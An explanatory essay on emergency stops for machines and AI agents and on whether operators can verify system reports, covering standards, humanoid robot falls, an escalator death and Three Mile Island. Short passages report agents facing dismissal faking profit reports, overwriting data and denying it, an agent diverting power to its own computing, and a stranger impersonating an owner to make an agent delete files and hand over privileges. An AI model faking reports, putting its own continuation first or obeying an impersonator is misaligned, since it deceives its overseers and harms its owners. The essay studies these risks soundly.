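# Emergency Stops for Autonomous Machines, and Whether a Human Can Verify What an AI Reports

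## What it takes to stop a machine and to check its reports

An autonomous machine works without a person directing each of its movements. Examples include factory robots, driverless cars, some missile batteries, and AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that act through tools such as a browser, a file system or a payment account. Such a machine usually has an operator, the person who supervises it and may stop it, on site or remotely. The operator needs a way to stop the machine and a way to know when to stop it.

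Stopping a machine is the older problem. In 1893, the US Congress required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engine driver could control a train's speed, as Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop*. Knowing when to stop a machine is harder, at least for a remote operator, who sees little beyond what its cameras and software send. In the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list interruptibility, legibility and human oversight among ten principles for managing AI agents. They also warn that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so human operators may struggle to verify the oversight itself.

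### Stops, holds and shutdowns

An emergency stop is a function that a single human action starts and that overrides all other functions, in order to avert or reduce a hazard. This follows the machinery definition from ISO (2006), the international standards body, which covers hazards to people, to the machine and to the work in progress. The 2015 edition of the standard keeps the single human action. Under that edition, according to ANSI, the US standards institute, the function should also be available at all times, and the machine must not run again until someone resets the stop. Resetting does not start the machine. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, releasing the emergency stop may only permit a restart, which normally takes a separate action.

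A protective stop needs no human decision. A sensor triggers it, typically a light curtain (a row of beams across an opening) or a switch on a safety door. DGUV's *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, calls for a protective-stop input on every industrial robot, physically separate from the emergency-stop input. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) also lists emergency, protective and normal stops as separate functions. In the European Union, remote-controlled machinery must stop automatically if it detects a fault in a safety-related part or if no validation signal arrives within a set time. A broken radio link therefore stops the machine even though nobody knows whether anything else is wrong.

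A hold is a suspension of activity that someone can lift once the conditions for resuming are met. The closest equivalent in the European Union's rules is the "operational stop", which leaves the motors powered, so the machine must monitor that it stays still. A hold is less disruptive than an emergency stop because work can pick up where it left off, but the operator must also decide whether there is evidence that the conditions for resuming have been met.

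A full shutdown ends the activity and removes what drives it. Pressing a red button does not always do this. Engineers sort stops into categories by whether and when the power goes off, and DGUV reserves the term "Emergency-Off" for disconnecting a machine from its electricity supply. For software, ending the running program is not enough. Perez points out that a halted AI agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already on their way to other systems, and that a clean stop has to close each of them.

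### The safe state

Any kind of stop should bring the system to a safe state, meaning one in which it poses no unacceptable danger. The standard for safety systems in the process industries defines this as the "state of the process when safety is achieved", as quoted in Instrumentation Tools' *What is Safe state ?*, a page on a trade forum. The definition rightly doesn't specify whether electrical power is on or off, because, as the same page explains, some processes are safe only while they keep running, and others have to pass through several intermediate states before they reach a safe state. Electropedia's *safe fall-back state* (2017), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, describes a safe state that a system reaches by giving up some of its functions.

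In a chemical plant, the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check, and an abrupt halt can cause the runaway reaction or toxic release that the stop was meant to prevent. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order. Stopping an escalator suddenly is less dangerous, but it can still throw riders off their feet. For ordinary halts, the Washington metro's escalators used a "glide stop", which brought the steps to rest over as much as 60 inches.

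A machine can also be in its safe state while the people who depend on it are still in danger. Perez imagines an AI agent that allocates energy and diverts power to its own computing, shutting down a country's desalination plants. Halting the agent ends the diversion, but capacity takes days to return, and until then people are short of drinking water.

### Four questions to ask of any stop

A button is only part of what makes a stop work. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, treats stopping as an institutional practice and asks four questions of any arrangement for it:

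- What can be stopped? This covers where in the system a stop can act, how fast, and what harm the stop itself may do.
- Who may order it, under what conditions, and against whose objection?
- What evidence justifies it?
- Whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting it?

An escalator is a simple case. The button halts the steps at once, anyone present may press it, the hazard is in plain view, and a layperson can judge when to stop the machine. People still fail to use the button. On February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and McCluskey died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped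 another rider that July, someone used the stop within about two minutes. Two incidents prove little, but they fit the view that a working button does not guarantee that anyone will press it.

Process plants rely more on expertise. Engineers set shutdown thresholds in advance, and US federal rules assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators, but the worker who first notices a leak may not be one of them. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond plant, California changed its refinery rules so that any employee may recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit may order one. On railways, a passenger can raise the alarm, but the driver and controllers have to account for nearby trains when making the stop.

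Both questions are least settled for AI agents. The developer, the company that deploys the agent and the firm whose servers it runs on can each stop part of the system, but Perez finds none that can stop all of it. An agent may also obey the wrong person. In one case Perez cites, a stranger got an agent to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges simply by changing a display name to match the owner's. The firm that profits from the agent largely judges for itself when the agent should be stopped, and it may be relying on records that the agent can alter.

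### The world, the report and the belief

Suppose an operator is watching a driverless warehouse truck from another city. A worker has fallen in aisle 7 (the state of the world), but the truck's screen shows "aisle 7 clear" (the system's report). The operator thinks the aisle is clear (the operator's belief) and lets the truck continue.

Any of these can differ from the others. Here the report is false and the operator believes it. If the screen correctly showed an obstacle but the operator took it for another false alarm, the report would be true and the operator's belief false. If the screen showed "clear" but the operator stopped the truck anyway because a colleague had phoned about the fall, only the report would be wrong, and no harm would follow.

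The screen is a self-report, which is information a system gives about itself or its surroundings through words, lamps, displays or logs. The telephone call is an independent check, meaning evidence about the same fact from a source that the reporting system cannot alter. A camera on the warehouse wall would also be an independent check if it had its own cable and recorder, but not if its pictures passed through the truck's software before reaching the operator.

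European law relies heavily on self-reports from autonomous mobile machinery. The Machinery Regulation requires the information a remote supervisor receives from the machine to give a "complete and accurate view" of its operation, movement and safe positioning. The supervisor may watch the working area "directly or indirectly", and the indirect view can come entirely from the machine. The regulation limits what depends on that view by requiring the machine's control system to perform its safety functions by itself, even while a supervisor is giving orders.

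A false "clear" can have several causes, and the remedy depends on the cause. The camera lens may be dirty. This is a sensor fault, with nothing in the system favoring one answer over another, and cleaning the lens or adding a different kind of sensor will help. The software may also misinterpret a good picture, mistaking what it shows for a tarpaulin on the floor. More cameras feeding the same software would probably lead to the same mistake, but a person looking at the raw picture might catch it.

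The remaining possibility is that the report is shaped to look good, because the process that produces it favors "clear" whatever is in the aisle. This can happen without the machine scheming. Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated emissions tests because the company programmed them to, and Perez notes that the managers and engineers were behind the scheme, not the cars. With AI agents, the shaping can happen inside the system. Perez describes an experiment in which financial agents facing dismissal faked profit reports, overwrote the raw data and denied it when confronted. Such experiments show that the behavior is possible, but he cautions that they use stylized dilemmas, that models often suspect a test, and that nobody knows how often it happens in the real world.

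Shaping is the worst of these for an operator because it can also affect the evidence used to check a report. A dirty lens does not change the maintenance log, but a system that shapes its reports to look good may also shape the log if it can write to it. A fault rate measured on a test bench may not hold once such a system is at work.

### How much a report is worth

Probability theory gives an exact measure of what an "OK" should do to the operator's belief. It is Bayes' rule, written in odds:

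posterior odds = prior odds × P(report "OK" | OK) / P(report "OK" | not OK)

The prior odds are the odds that all is well before the report arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds after it arrives. The fraction divides the probability of an "OK" report when all is well by P(report "OK" | not OK), the probability of an "OK" report when there is trouble. The larger this ratio, the more strongly the report supports the conclusion that all is well. If the ratio is 1, the report doesn't change the odds.

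Suppose there is a 1% chance of trouble in any given hour, and a sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not there is trouble. The prior odds that all is well are 99 to 1. The sensor is 0.99 / 0.01 = 99 times as likely to report "OK" when all is well as when there is trouble, so after an "OK" the posterior odds are 99 × 99 = 9,801 to 1. The report has reduced the risk of trouble from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 9,800.

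In the same example, 9,900 of every 10,000 hours are fine and 100 contain trouble. The sensor shows "OK" in 9,801 of the fine hours and one of the bad ones. It raises an alarm in the other 99 fine hours and the other 99 bad ones, so only half of its alarms are right, even though the sensor is very accurate. This partly explains why operators learn to ignore alarms.

If a system that always reports "OK" replaces the sensor, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the risk stays at 1 in 100. A system that never raises a false alarm but conceals half of its problems falls between these two cases.

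| Source of the "OK" | P("OK" given OK) | P("OK" given trouble) | Ratio | Risk after an "OK" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor right 99% of the time | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | about 1 in 9,800 |
| System that conceals half its troubles | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 in 199 |
| System that always reports "OK" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 |

A second display fed by the same source does not reduce the risk. If the first display shows "OK", the second will too, in a good hour or a bad one, so its ratio is 1. It can reveal a broken screen, but it gives the operator no new information about the aisle. A second sensor with the same accuracy and independent errors would multiply the odds by another 99 and reduce the risk to about 1 in 970,000.

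Real sensors fall somewhere between those extremes, and even a little dependence greatly increases the risk. If one miss in ten comes from a cause that blinds both sensors at once, such as smoke, the risk after two "OK"s is about 1 in 89,000, which is about eleven times the risk if the sensors were fully independent.

In practice, the denominator is the hard part to estimate. Trouble is rare, so an operator has few chances to learn how a system reports it, and trouble that the system conceals may never be counted. Overall accuracy does not help. If trouble occurs in 1% of hours, the system that always reports "OK" is right 99% of the time, the same as the good sensor. The good sensor shows "OK" in about 98 hours out of 100 and the useless system in all 100, but an operator who sees only the screens cannot tell whether fewer alarms mean fewer problems or fewer reports of them.

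## The factory stop button and the walking robot that falls when switched off

A worker beside a factory machine can usually see the danger without checking a screen. The engineers who developed the emergency stop could therefore concentrate on making sure the button works. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) specifies what the stop must do. IEC 60204-1, a standard on the electrical equipment of machines, covers how to build it from wires and switches.

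### What one press must do

The emergency stop overrides other functions, except those that protect people in other ways. Pressing the button must not disable fire suppression, for example, or a mechanism that frees a trapped person. Once pressed, the button latches, or stays down by itself, and start commands have no effect on the stopped machinery until somebody deliberately releases it.

Suppose a worker hits the stop button and reaches in to clear a jam. A colleague at another panel sees an idle machine and presses "start", but nothing happens because the button is latched. The colleague could still walk over and release it. ISO warns that an emergency stop does not count as protection against unexpected start-up. Maintenance crews instead lock the power supply in the "off" position and keep the key.

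In a large installation, the designer also has to decide in advance how much each button stops, known as its span of control. If the button beside a packing robot leaves the conveyor running, the conveyor may keep pushing boxes into a person the robot has pinned. If the button stops the whole hall, workers may hesitate to press it.

The most demanding requirement is that designers arrange the stop so that the decision to press it "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". Somebody who sees a sleeve go into the rollers should not have to work out what else will happen when the rollers stop. This is fair to that person only if the stop creates no new hazard, which the standard also requires but which is hard to achieve on some machines.

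### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, and the machine coasts or brakes mechanically to rest. A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the machine to rest under control, then cuts the power. This can be faster than a category 0 stop. For example, a heavy saw blade may coast for a long time without power, but its motor can brake it in seconds. A category 2 stop also stops the machine under control but leaves the power on.

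Only categories 0 and 1 qualify as emergency stops. Category 2 suits a hold, but the motors could still move the machine afterward if the controller sent a wrong command.

Cutting the power can also release whatever the power was holding in place. A raised arm may sag, and a magnetic clamp may drop its workpiece, so ISO notes that equipment such as magnetic chucks and brakes may have to keep operating. Makers of industrial robot arms solve most of this problem with spring-loaded brakes that clamp shut when the current fails. An arm with these brakes and a base bolted to the floor stays in place without power.

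### Why the stop has its own circuit

Engineers give a machine's emergency stop its own circuit. If the stop command had to pass through the program that plans the machine's movements, a fault in that program could both make the stop necessary and block the command.

In a typical design, current flows through two separate pairs of contacts in the button to a safety relay, which lets the motors run only while both currents arrive. Pressing the button forces the contacts apart and cuts the current. A severed cable or loose plug also cuts it, so most wiring faults stop the machine instead of disabling the button. The relay also compares the two circuits and blocks a restart if they don't match, which can expose one stuck contact before the other fails too. An operator watching an alarm screen, by contrast, takes the absence of a signal to mean that all is well.

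ISO 13849-1 rates such circuits by how often they are likely to fail dangerously, leaving the stop unable to work. Its performance levels run from a (the weakest) to e, and an emergency stop needs at least c. Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot from the US company Agility Robotics, has a safety controller rated d, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Level d allows a probability of dangerous failure between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. One robot running nonstop would have such a failure every 114 to 1,140 years on average. A fleet of a thousand would have about one to nine a year, though a failure injures somebody only if the stop is needed before anyone finds the fault.

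Because a wireless stop button has no cable whose breaking could reveal a fault, its transmitter sends a coded message many times a second, and the machine stops if no message arrives within a time limit. A short time limit causes needless stops whenever the radio link falters, but with a limit of half a second, a person walking toward the machine can cover another 80 centimeters before it begins to stop. A disconnected portable button would otherwise look just like an active one, so ISO 13850 requires some way of telling them apart, such as a button that lights up only while it is active.

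### Stopping time and safe distance

Even a perfect stop takes time, and a person can keep moving toward the hazard meanwhile. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855 turns this into a minimum distance between the hazard and the device that detects people:

S = K × T + C

K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the total time from when the person is detected to when the machine stops, and C is an allowance for how far someone can reach past the detector before it reacts. For a walking person, the standard sets K at 1,600 millimeters per second. For a light curtain with widely spaced beams, C is 850 millimeters, roughly the length of an arm.

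Suppose the curtain and safety relay guarding a robot arm take 0.1 seconds to respond, and the arm takes 0.4 seconds to stop. Then T is 0.5 seconds and S = 1,600 × 0.5 + 850 = 1,650 millimeters. If the brakes wear until the arm takes 0.6 seconds to stop, the curtain is 320 millimeters too close, so somebody has to remeasure the stopping time periodically.

| What triggers the stop | T in seconds | K × T in mm | S in mm |
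|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain, good brakes | 0.5 | 800 | 1,650 |
| Light curtain, worn brakes | 0.7 | 1,120 | 1,970 |
| A watcher who needs 1.5 seconds to notice and press, good brakes | 2.0 | 3,200 | 4,050 |

The last row is an illustration, since the standard's formula is for automatic detectors. It shows that a person with a button is slow, which is why ISO treats the emergency stop as a complement to guards and sensors and forbids using it to replace them. The button is for hazards that the designer did not foresee or that the sensors missed.

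### A robot that needs power to stand

A walking robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints. If a category 0 stop cuts the power, the robot falls, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans, chief technology officer of the safety company FORT Robotics, argues that the fall of a robot weighing about 150 pounds (68 kilograms) can be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. A driverless car that stops in a traffic lane poses a related problem.

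A rough calculation models the robot as a rigid rod 1.75 meters tall that starts to topple from five degrees off vertical. It hits the floor about 1.25 seconds later, with its head moving at about 7 meters per second, or 26 kilometers per hour. A person beside it who took one second to react would have time for less than half a step. A real robot with limp knees would crumple instead, landing sooner and closer to its feet.

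Agility Robotics had this problem with its own robot, Digit. The third generation had only a remote emergency stop, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, but because a lost signal had to stop the machine, Digit fell when communication with the controller failed. They later put a safety controller on board, separate from the main control system, and gave Digit a category 1 stop that also acts when communication is lost. According to heise, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over.

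A controlled stop is meant to prevent the fall, but it gives up some of the independence that made the factory button reliable. A category 0 stop doesn't depend on the robot's software, whereas during a controlled stop something has to keep the robot balanced for a second or more. If that is the same software that has just malfunctioned, the robot may fall anyway or keep moving. A safety controller can limit the damage by cutting the power after a fixed time, whatever the robot is doing. The designer then has to choose between a short limit, which risks more falls, and a long one, which gives a malfunctioning robot more time to hurt someone.

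Other proposals allow for some falls. Synapticon's *Humanoid Robot Safety*, a supplier's case study, describes "Safe Guided Falling", in which the motor drives resist joint movement and the system steers the robot through a controlled descent. Automate's *POSITRON Whitepaper*, also a supplier's document, claims that this kind of damping keeps the robot upright. That is hard to accept for damping alone, which can slow a collapse but exerts no force on a stationary joint and so cannot hold up a leaning robot.

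The white paper also proposes replacing a fixed safety distance with a zone that changes with the area the robot could fall into. That area is large. If a robot needs 1.6 seconds from detecting a person to standing still, a walking person covers 2.56 meters in that time. If the robot may still topple at the end, the designer has to add its height, which brings the total to 4.31 meters before counting outstretched arms or the robot's own travel. A zone that shrinks when the robot is stable and slow would take up less floor space. But its boundary would depend on the robot's estimate of its posture and of where people are, so an error in that estimate would put the boundary in the wrong place.

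Bivans wants fewer emergency stops. In his scheme, a robot slows down, changes route or pauses as risk rises, and exchanges messages with a site-wide controller and with devices that workers wear. Slowing early is sensible and should reduce the sudden stops that workers learn to resent. The wearable warning looks much less useful, because Bivans envisages it arriving milliseconds before the robot loses its balance, and a person walks only eight centimeters in 50 milliseconds.

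Barriers have been the dependable protection so far. Agility has kept every Digit it deployed behind one when the robot's motion or stability could endanger people, and hopes the fifth generation will work without barriers at a safe distance from people. In 2025 its then chief product officer, Melonee Wise, counted "zero" humanoids that could safely share a space with people in this way, and told a trade conference that the industry lacked even the basic red-button stop, as Tech Briefs (2025) reported. Wise also explained that wheeled warehouse robots stay safe by touching nothing, which doesn't work for humanoids because their job is to pick things up.

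### The draft standard and the European rules

ISO 13850 leaves some room for a controlled descent, because designers can choose the shutdown sequence and a suitable rate of deceleration, and the stop may trigger other functions if these reduce the risk. But it does not specify how long a robot may take to sit down or how to test a fall. The standards for particular kinds of robot do not settle these questions either. BSI, the British standards body, points out that the one for driverless trucks excludes self-balancing machines, the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of mobility, and the one for service robots excludes factories.

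ISO is therefore drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced. As a standard for one type of machine, it will take precedence over ISO 13850 wherever the two differ, so it can set different stop rules for these robots. ISO's *Robotics* entry lists it as a committee draft under review. The draft covers workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, but not homes or robots that a person steers continuously by remote control.

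Once the committee agrees, at least 75% of the national bodies that vote must still approve a draft standard and then a final draft, according to ISO's monthly bulletin (2026). Novanta, a components maker that takes part in the work, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that it began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. Publication is therefore unlikely before mid-2028. The group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to reach them, Novanta says. That is reasonable while designs are changing so fast, but it will make good tests essential, especially as manufacturers are helping to write the standard, including Agility, which supplies the project leader in the US delegation.

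A study group at the engineering association IEEE has been working on what such tests would need. The group identified physical stability as the main safety problem of humanoids, MIT Technology Review reported. Its framework calls for measurable definitions of stability, test methods and rules for how a robot should behave when it falls, according to The Robot Report.

On December 2, 2026, China's industry ministry announced a consultation on whether to draft mandatory national standards for humanoid robots, including one on mechanical safety and one on electrical safety. The state news agency Xinhua reported the announcement in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026). The only standard the article describes in detail concerns ethics and would require a single control to switch off a robot's emotional mode.

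The European Union's Machinery Regulation will apply from January 20, 2027, before any of this is ready. It covers autonomous mobile machinery, meaning machines that move and perform their essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. Such a machine must either work in an enclosed zone or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. If it has a remote supervisor, that person may only start it, stop it, or move it to a safe position and state. The machine must alert the supervisor to dangers that require intervention, and must not run while the supervisory function is inactive.

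The hard part of stopping a factory humanoid will be getting it into a safe state. A wheeled robot can usually reach one by braking, but a humanoid may have to sit down first. For the first year or more, its maker will have to justify the method without a dedicated international standard. The EU's AI Act requires a "stop" button or something similar for high-risk AI systems, but it does not define a safe state.

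### The escalator at Davis station

The escalator that trapped Steven McCluskey at Davis station in February 2026 had none of these complications. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that about 12 people walked past before somebody called emergency services, roughly 18 minutes after the fall. Braddish's *Escalator accident* describes one man who appeared to watch briefly and then turned away.

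Indifference does not explain everything, because two people pulled at McCluskey briefly before moving on, as Perez notes, and the caller also tried to help. All three saw that something was wrong, but none of them pressed the stop button, which was the quickest remedy. They may not have noticed it, or may not have realized they were allowed to press it.

Permission and training are not enough either. Airline pilots must abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, yet they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites. The aviation industry has responded with automatic warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

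On July 31 a rider on the same escalator fell backward, and the machinery caught the rider's clothing at the bottom. The person just ahead pressed the stop button, WHDH (2026) reported, and the rider escaped with a hand injury. Someone who cannot breathe will usually survive if the machine is stopped within about two minutes, but will usually die if it takes more than twenty.

The transit authority's publicity campaign or the news of McCluskey's death may have helped. But the July rider also had someone within reach, whereas McCluskey fell shortly before five in the morning and the people who saw him were passing on a parallel staircase. We can't tell from two cases which of these differences mattered.

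Publicizing the buttons may also encourage people to press them for no reason. Washington's transit authority once kept its buttons inconspicuous because it feared pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. London advertises a fine for misuse. In the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026), the fire department in Cambridge, which borders Somerville, now advises riders to look for the buttons at the top and bottom of each escalator as they approach.

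## Three Mile Island and the lamp that showed a command instead of a valve

On March 28, 1979, the Unit 2 reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and partly melted over a few hours, although it had shut itself down eight seconds after the trouble began, as its designers intended. Unlike people on the stairs at Davis station, the four men in charge could not see the hazard. The reactor was inside a sealed building, and they knew its condition only through instruments.

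The accident is still the most serious at a US commercial nuclear plant, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. The health effects were too small to detect. The roughly two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

### How a reactor overheated after it shut down

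In this type of reactor, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. The accident began when the pumps feeding that second supply stopped. The reactor's water grew hotter and expanded, and the rising pressure opened a pilot-operated relief valve (PORV). The valve let steam out through a drain pipe into a tank. It should have closed a few seconds later, when the pressure had fallen, but it stuck open.

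| Time (a.m.) | In the plant | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 4:00:36 | The feedwater pumps stop | The first alarms sound |
| 4:00:44 | Control rods drop and end the chain reaction | |
| 4:00:49 | The relief valve should close but sticks open | A lamp indicates that the valve's power is off |
| About 4:03 | Two emergency cooling pumps start automatically | The visible water level keeps rising |
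| About 4:05 | The leak continues | An operator turns off one pump and throttles the other |
| About 4:06 | Water begins to boil inside the reactor system | The level rises further, and operators start draining water |
| 4:15 | A disc on the overfull drain tank bursts | Nobody connects this with the relief valve |
| 5:14 to 5:41 | Steam in the pipes shakes the main coolant pumps | Operators turn off all four, fearing damage |
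| 6:22 | The leak ends | Operators close a backup valve, the block valve |
| About 7:20 | Emergency water flows at full rate again | Operators keep it on for only 18 minutes |

The fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive material in it continues to decay. Immediately after shutdown, this decay heat is about 6% of the heat that fission was producing, or roughly 160 megawatts for a reactor of this size, which runs at about 2,700 megawatts of heat. An hour later it is still around 27 megawatts, enough to boil away about a tonne of water a minute if nothing else removes the heat.

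A robot arm with spring-loaded brakes can sit safely without power, but a reactor, even after it shuts down, is safe only if water covers the core and something carries the heat away. At Three Mile Island, as much as two-thirds of the 12-foot core may have stood above the water by 6:48 a.m. The metal tubes around the fuel reacted with steam to produce hydrogen, some of which exploded in the containment building that afternoon.

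### What the lamp measured

An electric current through a solenoid, a coil that acts as a magnet, opened the relief valve. A lamp on the control panel showed whether that current was on. When the pressure dropped, the control system cut the current and the lamp went out. The operators assumed that the valve had closed, but the lamp showed only that the system had commanded it to close.

The alternative is direct indication, a signal taken from the valve itself, such as from a switch that the valve's stem touches when it moves. The odds formula for weighing a report shows the difference. Suppose a relief valve sticks open once in every 50 times it opens. Before anyone looks at the lamp, the odds that the valve has closed are 49 to 1. The lamp indicates "power off" whether the valve closes or sticks, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 49 to 1.

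The lamp had some use, because it could reveal when the control system had failed to cut the current. But it would have matched the valve's position nearly every time, which hid the fact that it showed only the command.

### Why the operators cut back the emergency cooling

The two emergency pumps started because the pressure was low, and they delivered about 1,000 gallons a minute. About two and a half minutes later, control room operator Edward Frederick turned one off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. In the first 100 minutes the reactor system lost some 32,000 gallons, or 320 a minute on average. The automatic system had been supplying about three times the average loss, and Frederick cut the supply to less than a third of that loss. If the crew had left the pumps alone, the accident would have been a minor inconvenience to the plant's owner.

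Frederick was responding to the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling loop. Steam at the top of the tank cushions changes in pressure. If water fills the tank, which operators call "going solid", the pressure becomes hard to control and the system may be damaged. The crew's training had stressed avoiding this. Frederick later testified that the rising level "led me to believe that the high pressure injection was excessive".

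No instrument showed how much water was in the reactor vessel. The vessel is always full in normal operation, so there seemed to be no need for one, as the NRC explains. The operators used the pressurizer as a proxy and assumed that if it had enough water, the core did too. Ignoring changes in the water's density, the relationship is:

water in pressurizer = total water − volume of the rest of the loop + steam in the rest of the loop

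As long as there is no steam outside the pressurizer, its water level rises and falls with the amount of water in the system. Suppose the pressurizer has room for 10 units, the rest of the loop holds 90, and the system contains 95 units of water. The pressurizer then holds 5 units and is half full. If 10 units of water leak out and 13 units of steam form around the core, the rest of the loop has room for only 77 of the remaining 85 units of water, so the other 8 are in the pressurizer. Its gauge has risen from 50% to 80% while the system has lost about a tenth of its water.

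The gauge was accurate throughout, but the leak had invalidated the assumption that its reading indicated the condition of the core. A second gauge on the pressurizer would have been misleading in the same way.

Pressure was a better guide. At the reactor's normal pressure of about 2,155 pounds per square inch, water boils at around 645°F, so water at 580°F stays liquid. At 1,200 pounds per square inch, water boils at just under 570°F, so the same water boils without getting any hotter. The operators could read both temperature and pressure, but they had to compare them with the boiling point themselves during the emergency. The short-term remedies in the NRC's *Discussion of TMI Lessons Learned Short Term Requirements* include a subcooling meter, which shows how far the water is below its boiling point.

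People should sometimes be able to override an automatic safety system. A fault in automatic equipment probably started the accident, when water leaked into the air lines that controlled valves in the feedwater system. Emergency pumps left on indefinitely can also overfill a reactor system that isn't leaking. A better rule than banning overrides would let operators cut the flow only when they have evidence that the water is well below boiling. A high pressurizer level does not provide that evidence.

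### The evidence that contradicted the lamp

The drain pipe below the relief valve was hot. One emergency procedure listed 200°F as the sign of an open valve, and another required operators to close the block valve at 130°F. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered readings of about 230°F, and the recorded data reached 285°F. But this valve or another one had been leaking slightly for some time, so the pipe usually registered close to 200°F. Zewe also expected it to stay hot for a while because the valve had just opened.

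Each explanation was reasonable by itself, but together they made a real leak look only slightly worse than normal conditions. Plant staff had also been ignoring their own 130°F procedure, which would have had them close the block valve before March 28.

The escaping water left other traces. It filled the drain tank until the pressure burst the disc at 4:15, and it ran into a sump at the bottom of the containment building, where an alarm had already signaled high water at 4:11. A worker in another building phoned Frederick to say that an instrument there showed more than six feet of water in the sump. Frederick checked the control room computer and found the same reading. The two readings confirmed the flood but did not show where the water came from. He sensibly recommended turning off the sump pumps so that they would not send possibly radioactive water out of the building, but the relief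 valve stayed open.

These clues arrived among more than a hundred alarms, most of which sounded within the first few minutes. Craig Faust, the other control room operator, said afterward, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The crew could not tell from the alarms which few readings bore on the same question. Together, even weak clues could have outweighed the lamp. Suppose, for illustration, that a pipe this hot is 20 times as likely with the valve open as with it closed. The odds that the valve is closed then fall from 49:1 to 49:20, leaving a 29% chance that it is open. If the flooded sump is equally strong evidence, it raises that chance to 89%, provided the two clues have no common cause other than an open valve.

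The crew could also have tested the relief valve by closing the block valve, without first working out what the clues meant. This would have stopped any leak through the relief valve, and if the pressure then rose, they would have known where the water was going. The test carried little risk, because separate safety valves still protected the system against excessive pressure. When somebody closed the block valve at 6:22, the pressure did begin to rise. But the crew didn't realize how much water they had lost, and nearly another hour passed before they restored the full flow of emergency water.

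### Direct indication, and how it can fail

In July 1979, an NRC task force recommended that plants directly indicate the position of relief and safety valves or install a reliable device to detect flow through them. The recommendation became part of the action plan that followed the accident and, according to the NRC's *Task II.D*, applied to all licensed plants and license applicants. The requirement is now in federal regulations, and the NRC's *References and Guidance* lists it as "Direct Indication of Relief and Safety Valve Position".

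Detecting flow through a valve has an advantage over detecting the valve's position, because escaping water endangers the core. *Acoustic Monitoring of Relief Valve Position* (1980), a report from EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, covers sensors that detect flow by picking up the sound of fluid passing through a valve.

| Condition of the valve | Lamp on the solenoid's power | Position sensor | Flow sensor |
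|---|---|---|---|
| Closes when commanded | Power off | Closed | No flow |
| Sticks open | Power off | Open | Flow |
| Closes but leaks past a worn seal | Power off | Closed | Flow, if the leak is large enough |

The table assumes that the sensors work. One utility, the Supply System, warned the NRC that radiation and repeated heating and cooling could change how position indicators behave over time, and wanted provision for regular checks, tests and calibration. NRC staff asked the Nuclear Safety Information Center to search incident reports for problems with valve position indicators, and concluded from the results in 1985 that indicators rarely showed an open valve as closed or the reverse. However, the search could find only errors that somebody had noticed and reported. Direct indication also fails if somebody falsifies the signal on its way to the control room.

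The BWR Owners' Group's *Regulatory Relaxation for the Post Accident SRV Position Indication System* (2004) argued that separate valve indicators for use after an accident had not brought the expected safety benefit. The group had an obvious interest in dropping equipment that its members had to maintain. But its argument is more plausible for boiling-water reactors than it would have been for Three Mile Island, because operators of boiling-water reactors can read the water level in the reactor vessel itself.

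Even an accurate indicator helps only if someone notices it. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator at Three Mile Island saw that the backup feedwater pumps were running, but missed two lights showing that valves on their pipes were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the lights, and nobody knows why he missed the other. For eight minutes the pumps sent no water to the steam generators. This made little difference to the outcome, though it distracted the crew as they tried to understand the larger problem.

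Knowing that a valve is stuck is of little use without a way to isolate it. The NRC's *Issue 70 PORV and Block Valve Reliability* describes a further requirement that block valves be able to close when a relief valve sticks open. Tests of the relief valves were extensive, but at the time of that evaluation the industry had tested few block valves.

### Operator error or design error

The NRC attributes the accident to personnel error, design deficiencies and component failures. That is fair, but it leaves open how much each contributed. One way to judge that is to ask whether different people with the same instruments and training would have done better.

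There is some evidence that they would not. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived at about 4:45, having taken no part in the crew's earlier decisions. He noticed that the pressurizer level was very high while the pressure was low, a combination he had never seen. It was a sign of the leak, but Kunder did not recognize it as one either. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the operators' training had not prepared them for it and had helped turn a minor event into a dangerous one. Frederick reduced the flow because he was following that training.

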